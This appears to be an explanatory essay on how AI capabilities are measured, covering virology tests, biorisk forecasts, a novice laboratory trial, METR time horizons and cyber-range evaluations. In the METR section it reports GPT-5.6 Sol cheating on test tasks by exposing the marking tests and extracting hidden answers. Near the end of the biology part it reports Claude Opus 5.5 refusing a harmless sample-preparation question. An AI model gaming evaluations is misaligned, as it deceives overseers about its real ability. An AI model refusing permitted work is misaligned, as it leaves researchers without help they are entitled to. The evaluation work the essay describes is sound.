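After the test, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but when asked whether they used language models in their work, they all said no. These virologists had just been answering graduate-level questions, so their answers do not seem to fit Lovely's explanation that people miss progress because few of them have such questions to ask. The evidence is anecdotal, and some of them may have tried an early chatbot and sensibly given up on it. Habits have changed since. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI a lot, though it helped them less in the laboratory.

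The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and checks them against events, surveyed people with more reason to follow AI. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. According to the Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some ran or worked in top molecular biology laboratories, and others had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity.

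The researchers asked when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most participants thought this would happen after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then made the comparison and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The participants had made their forecasts some months earlier, before this happened, but the study didn't come out until July. Hindustan Times describes the 2026 scores of 55% to 61% as level with top teams, which is hard to reconcile with o3 reaching that level at 43.8%, unless the teams answered a different selection of questions.

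The superforecasters made the same error as the biologists, so biologists' ignorance of AI doesn't fully explain it. Nobody on either panel had seen a model take the test alongside a team of virologists, and reading about AI was no substitute for that. The forecasters may also have overrated the virologists. If they expected a good team to get nearly everything right, they would naturally think a model needed years to catch up. SecureBio itself had expected individual experts to do better than they did.

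The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the top team by early 2026. Taken literally, these estimates imply that o3's result should have multiplied the experts' estimate of the risk by five.

However, when the Institute questioned another panel after that result was public, the median was again 0.3%. The panel had different members and was given a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that the 1.5% was partly a reaction to an imagined world. If people who think an ability is five years away are asked to suppose that it arrives next year, they will probably assume that many other things have sped up too. Once the ability arrives and daily life goes on, the same score seems less alarming.

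The Institute has since found more cases in which experts underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regularly surveyed group of scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, how well the best model would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute says the 2026 result will therefore be at least 33%, and concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts and superforecasters had also guessed too low on three older tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

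The programming result is less dramatic when counted in problems. The section had 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The forecast of 14% was equivalent to solving about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. On this count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already solve. The forecast was still much too low, but on a test with only 15 problems, a small step can look like five years of progress.

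The same panel also makes much longer-range forecasts, which nobody can check yet. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Institute defines artificial general intelligence as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists, and if so, expects it in 2050. The panel's record on tests is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it is a poor guide to how much too late, because the definition requires far more than a test score.

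### From a test score to a threshold

Developers' biological thresholds concern what people can do with a model. The first is usually whether the model could give someone with basic scientific training enough help to make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is relevant to this question but cannot settle it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the early research, argued that a claim about risk requires a sound account of how a model could lead to harm and a robust test of that account. Most of the studies it examined were speculative or had weak methods.

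A troubleshooting test starts after someone has run an experiment, noticed that it failed and described the failure in technical language. A novice has to get that far first. SecureBio partly accepts this objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same models can bring a novice to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which they would then most need an expert. This is plausible, but the test can't show whether novices would get that far, because it included only models and virologists.

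The results with novices suggest that users fail to draw on much of a model's ability. In a study by Scale AI's research division, novices with access to language models scored 28% on the test, about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices may have had older models, so the comparison is only rough.

Models also have weaknesses that a troubleshooting test does not reveal. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. Biologists had checked every task. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though they often could with a one-sentence hint. An expert user could supply that hint, but a beginner would not know that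 the model needed it. The researchers counted the laboratory's actual decision as the right one, which it may not always have been. They also work for Gamow Labs, a company seeking partners for this kind of testing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, describes a related problem with older tests, whose charts and images come from published papers that may leave out the ambiguous results laboratories see every day.

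Estimating risk from ability takes further assumptions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It estimates that if AI raised that share by 10 percentage points, and a separate study of attack planning also gave significant results, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimate is highly uncertain, and its main input, the share of people who could make the pathogen, has to be measured by testing novices in a laboratory because quizzing models can't provide it.

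### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received safety training and a list of materials but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

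The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so this result is no evidence that models helped.

The trial is weak evidence that the models did not help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. Given the actual success rate of about 7% without models, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

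Hong and colleagues therefore looked for smaller effects. On growing human cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main measure. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and are unlikely to have nearly tripled a novice's success on an average task. The interval does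 not apply to later models, and the trial did not test getting the materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the tasks into one continuous project.

Tacit knowledge is one explanation for why models that outscored virologists on a test helped novices so little. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Some participants may also have been poor at getting useful answers from the models, as 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

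Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that models often recommended the wrong materials when participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and concluded that frequent wrong advice was a barrier alongside tacit knowledge. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, but checking advice against old conversations does not show how many people would succeed by following it. Knowing which barrier mattered more would help predict the next trial, because better models could quickly fix wrong advice but would do less for a person who cannot tell whether their cells are dying.

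This kind of evidence takes a long time to produce. The last session was on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later, so analysis and publication took about three times as long as the experiment. By then GPT-5, the newest model in the trial, was six months old, and participants had only had it for the last two weeks of the trial. The reanalysis came out in November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial ended. The trial also took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, based on average attendance, while a developer can rerun a set of questions on a new model automatically.

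The same few experts also worked on several of these studies. Luca Righetti, who works at METR, co-wrote both the Institute's 2025 risk study and the trial, and Jon Sanders co-wrote the risk study and the reanalysis. Funding came from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though neither had authority over the design. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. That could pay for more trials, although developers would again be among the funders.

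### Forecasts that were too high

The trial is the main evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI. Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

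| Median forecast of how many would complete the core tasks | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate for both success rates, though with only 17 virologists the differences between groups are uncertain. Most of their error came from overestimating the novices. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, more than four times the true figure. The improvement they expected from models was the smallest in the table and the closest to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. So the virologists may have judged reasonably well how much a chatbot helps but underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner.

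If so, both groups of forecasters probably overestimated human performance. One group expected that models would not match a team of virologists until after 2030, and the other expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed unaided. A human baseline would have corrected both mistakes, and it is the part of an evaluation that most needs human time.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given their record on programming tests, these forecasts may again be too low, but it was reasonable to take into account that the trial had produced much less than they expected.

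### Precaution before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI made their decisions before the trial had produced any results. In May 2025, a month before the first session, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explains that these safeguards correspond to a threshold called CBRN-3, which covers significant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical background. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, but had not established that it had.

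OpenAI followed in July, while the novices were still at work. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having "High" biological capability under its own framework. It too said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year, and Hindustan Times reports that results such as those on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced developers' decisions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, xAI added safeguards as a direct result of the paper on the test, though the Center helped build the test and so has an interest in it being seen as influential.

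The trial suggests that the models of that summer were less useful to novices than their test scores implied. The precaution still wasn't a mistake, because the companies would have had to wait until February 2026 for the result while selling ever better models, and the result did not rule out a doubling of a novice's chances.

Precautions can hinder legitimate researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. The on-screen notice said the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. Four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered the same question. A molecular biologist graded the best answers from two of them at 85%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's older Opus 5. This was a single harmless question, so the result is weak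 evidence about dangerous ones, but a safeguard on one company's model protects less if a free model can do the same work.

By late 2026 Anthropic had therefore tightened its precautions, and OpenAI was looking for abilities well beyond troubleshooting. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of the biological tests that OpenAI reported in November. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it invents methods of computational biology. In a third, designed by the company Sequitur Research, it carries out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. OpenAI calls the first two tests exploratory, and Sequitur describes the third the same way. None of them measures whether a novice can do more with the model than without it. Answering the question that both companies left open in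 2025 would require another laboratory trial with current models.

Even that would leave out some of the people who worry Anthropic. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists. Such research may have a legitimate purpose, and outsiders cannot easily judge from Anthropic's account what these users intended. But a scientist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the novices in the trial often could not, so a small uplift for novices does not imply a small one for scientists.

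## Task length, where the measuring instrument reached its limit

METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Whenever models improve, METR needs longer tasks and people to time on them, whereas SecureBio can reuse its virology questions. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to outdo each other's scores, and that investors studied METR's chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tapering off. By then METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

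### How METR turns working hours into a score

Most tests record progress for only a few years. Models reach saturation, scoring so high that the test no longer separates them, and the harder test that replaces it produces scores that can't be compared with the old ones. METR avoided this problem by timing people on several tests of very different difficulty, which put all the tests on one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

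*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, combined 66 very short tasks with HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of longer ones. The short tasks take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, while most experts need hours to make progress on a problem in RE-Bench. Other tasks fall in between, such as training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories), which takes a person about 45 minutes. Software can mark the answers to all the tasks.

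METR hires people to do the tasks and records how long they take. These people have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions as the model and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when checking the task.

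The model gets a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and budget. METR adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then has the model attempt each task in the main set six times. These runs, about 1,000 in all, should take a day but in practice take at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review any run in which the model may have cheated.

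METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* sets the position of the curve and *β* its steepness. Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* gives the formula that METR (2026) uses for any horizon:

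horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A model with an *h* of two hours and a *β* of 1 would succeed half the time on two-hour tasks, 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be just over a minute, but METR doesn't report that figure, because a few broken tasks or a slightly different curve would change it greatly.

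METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of its data. It draws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Drawing by family matters because two similar tasks provide less information than two unrelated ones.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

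### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

The table gives METR's measurements for models at or near the frontier when they were released. Lee (2026) collected most of them in April 2026 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | not found | Lee |
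| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 40 minutes | not found | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | not found | Lee |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | not found | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the doubling time, which METR originally put at seven months, might have fallen to four in 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and obtained doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024 (METR, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one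 by eight and an 89-day one by 17.

The trend is much more certain than any recent point on it. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 5.6 months, and at the top it would be 3.5. But the top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap of about 15 months of progress at four-month doublings. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

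METR has also had to correct its curve-fitting. Until 3 March 2026, its software added a penalty that kept it from finding the curve that best matched the data. Such penalties generally flatten the curve, which moves the point of 50% success to longer tasks for a model that solves most of the tasks. METR says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is equivalent to a little over a month of progress and is far smaller than the uncertainty METR had already reported.

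Lee thought the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability since the first reasoning models in 2024, so an artefact is less likely to be the whole explanation. It warned, however, that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Whether human time is a good ruler

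The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called it flawed to measure difficulty by human working time. One task, writing software to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A task may take people a long time because it is tedious or because it is hard, and tedium need not slow a model.

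*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI models, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Longer tasks were generally harder for the models, but between two and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

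This supports part of Marcus's objection but does not account for the acceleration. Models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon doubled about every six months. On the harder stretch, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months, or a little under five if Opus 4.6's horizon was at the bottom of its interval.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its researchers' peers. Real work often involves other people, scarce resources and irreversible mistakes, but most of METR's tasks involve none of these. On the messier half of the longer tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

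METR concedes most of the point about realism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and it found that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when software marks it. It also says that its task times suit a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knows the project would often be faster. In its follow-up study, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the horizons differed and some of the data were weaker. METR therefore defends the trend but gives up the idea that one horizon describes a model's ability in general. Witkin's 30% figure covers models from early 2025 and earlier, so by itself it can't show how much messiness holds back current ones.

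*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in METR's human task times could affect its results. METR treats each time as exact, even when it comes from one or two attempts, and ignores the people who failed. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in the times and included the failed attempts. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because it implied that the tasks were longer than METR had recorded. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

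If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and models' horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Sydney Von Arx of METR has said, in a remark quoted by Thompson, that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Most of the critics' evidence concerns claims about jobs or superintelligence that go beyond what METR measured. For recognising a new capability, the problem with the hardest tasks is more serious.

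### Five tasks at the top

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next month METR (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

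Six attempts at each of five tasks make 30 runs, but these provide much less information than single attempts at 30 different tasks. If a model either always solves a task or always fails it, as GPT-5 did on two-thirds of tasks near its horizon, the 30 runs provide little more information than five. A model able to solve half of all 16-hour tasks would then have a more than one-in-three chance of solving either at most one of the five or at least four. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

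The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR says it measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The intervals do not account for errors in those times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in all human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because the shortage of long tasks had already made them so wide.

Models can also cheat on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had run on its standard harness. METR (2026) reports that on one task the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

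GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these runs. The lowest figure treats every cheat as a failure, though the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and the highest treats every cheat as a success, which credits the model with work it did not do. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between those two figures corresponds to about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a reliable measure.

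METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far above the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, so METR had more evidence than the score. But OpenAI had to approve the public summary, so readers had to rely on a text the developer had reviewed to learn how METR reached its judgment.

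### One model, two scores on one day

The same model can get very different scores on the same test even when nobody cheats. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long session.

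OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, but with the standard harness it scored less than two-thirds of the maximum. Readers who saw only the first score would conclude that the test had reached its limit, while those who saw only the second would conclude that it could still measure plenty of improvement.

The higher score is the better estimate of what Astra can do when properly equipped. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like comparison with other companies' models, because the higher one also reflects differences between harnesses. Neither score shows how much OpenAI's features would help on other long tasks. Few readers of a launch announcement will have looked at a harness, so someone who understands it has to explain this.

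The same problem affects time horizons. METR chooses among several harnesses for each model, including ones made by developers. This makes sense if the aim is to draw out each model's best performance, but part of any gain from one model to another may then come from the harness.

### What longer human baselines would cost

METR could respond to the shortage of long tasks by writing more and timing people on them. The following illustrative calculation uses invented numbers of tasks and runs.

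Suppose an evaluator wants 20 tasks of 16 hours each, with three people completing each one. That takes 20 × 3 × 16 = 960 expert hours, or half a working year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and the evaluator then needs 128-hour tasks. The same design would take 7,680 hours, about four working years.

METR hires contractors for these runs, so its own staff do not have to supply the hours. Its staff has been doubling every two to three years, or growing by 26% to 41% a year, while the hours in this example grow by 700%. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for machine-learning experts in another study, 7,680 hours would cost about $1.2 million. METR can afford that, but it would have more trouble finding 60 specialists who could each spare more than three weeks.

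The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is seven months, the second year's tasks would last 52 hours and the baselines would take about 3,150 expert hours, compared with about 16,500 if it is 89 days. The example assumes that everyone succeeds. METR bases its times only on successful attempts, so if half of all attempts failed after taking just as long, the hours would double. The example also leaves out the work of writing and testing the tasks.

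An evaluator can reuse its old tasks for every later model without timing people on them again. But it cannot make a long task by combining short ones. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up.

Spending more money eventually stops helping, because hiring more people lets an evaluator time more tasks at once but doesn't make any one person finish sooner. If four-month doublings continued for about 21 months, the tasks in this example would reach 640 hours, or four months of full-time work. By the time a person finished one, the horizon would have doubled again.

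### Cheaper ways to measure

Experts need far less time to estimate how long a task would take than to do it. METR already relied on estimates for most of its long tasks, and its November 2026 update relies on them even more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated times than those in the old set. The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In its title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

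ErnestScribbler's results suggest that estimates of task length are good enough to measure the trend if their errors are similar at every length. But the errors may differ, because people often underestimate how long a large project will take. If they underestimate long tasks more than short ones, the chart will understate the rate of progress. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would help detect this.

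Using fewer human runs per task is a good way to save time. One run on each of 20 tasks takes a third of the time that three runs do. Alternatively, an evaluator could spend the original 960 hours on 60 tasks with one run each. Each task's time would be less certain, but random errors would partly cancel across tasks, and the evaluator could test the model on three times as many problems. However, if a task's only run fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the task is hard or broken. Somebody would also have to write 40 more tasks, which may take longer than running them.

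METR has tried replacing timed runs with interviews. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person produce the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Two of the most active contributors helped METR estimate that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. Six AI models then worked on the problem with up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

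This took a few conversations instead of thousands of hours, and the score has no fixed ceiling. But METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The method also benefited from a public record of 82 improvements people had already made, and few kinds of work have such a record.

METR can also evaluate a single release with a few demanding tasks. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five over 10 business days, including a version of the speedrun with a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess (METR, 2026). Five tasks are too few for a trend line, but the evaluator has more time to study how the model succeeds or fails.

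OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids artificial tasks by estimating how often the company's agents complete real research tasks given to them by staff. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, if the mix of tasks stayed similar.

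Higher reliability has been much harder to reach. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes. The figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the models' favour. Extrapolations of METR's chart gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. METR expected its 80% and 50% trends to stay very similar, so these results are evidence that real work differs from METR's tasks in more than length.

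The extrapolations came from other people, who converted general capability scores into time horizons after METR had stopped giving firm values. Some of the gap also arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolations about three to four times too high. Field data also have weaknesses, because the company chooses what to publish and its staff choose which tasks to delegate. Staff might hand over easier work than they keep, or try the agents on problems they expect to be too hard.

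Open-ended tasks test something closer to the judgment that real research needs, but people have to grade them. In one part of METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A model that could design evaluations well would partly relieve the shortage of evaluators. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

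## Hacking ability, seen first by developers, a government institute and a victim

Evaluators can confirm a successful hack much faster than they can find out whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory. In a common kind of test called "capture the flag", they hide a piece of data (the flag) in a computer system, and a model passes if it returns the flag. They find it much harder to learn whether a model could attack a real company, which has security staff and alarms and has not agreed to take part. In 2026, two developers, a British government institute and a company that OpenAI's agents broke into each learned part of the answer, at different times.

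### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff were the first to see how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the public heard about it earlier than the company intended, when a blog post leaked through human error and a badly configured publishing system. The post warned of coming models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Vulnerabilities are software flaws that attackers can use.

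Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Their post lists 26 contributors, almost as many people as METR employed in total that month.

Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair their software first. It named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million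 in donations to open-source security groups. The organisations were given the model to find flaws in their own software, not to measure its ability.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model captured 73% of the flags on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each of these tasks tests a single skill, while a real attack takes dozens of steps across many computers. The institute had therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around to taking complete control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

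Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative. It was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack, but an evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have seen no sign of this ability.

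The result may understate or overstate the model's ability to carry out real attacks. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. But the range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

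The institute then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results, along with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

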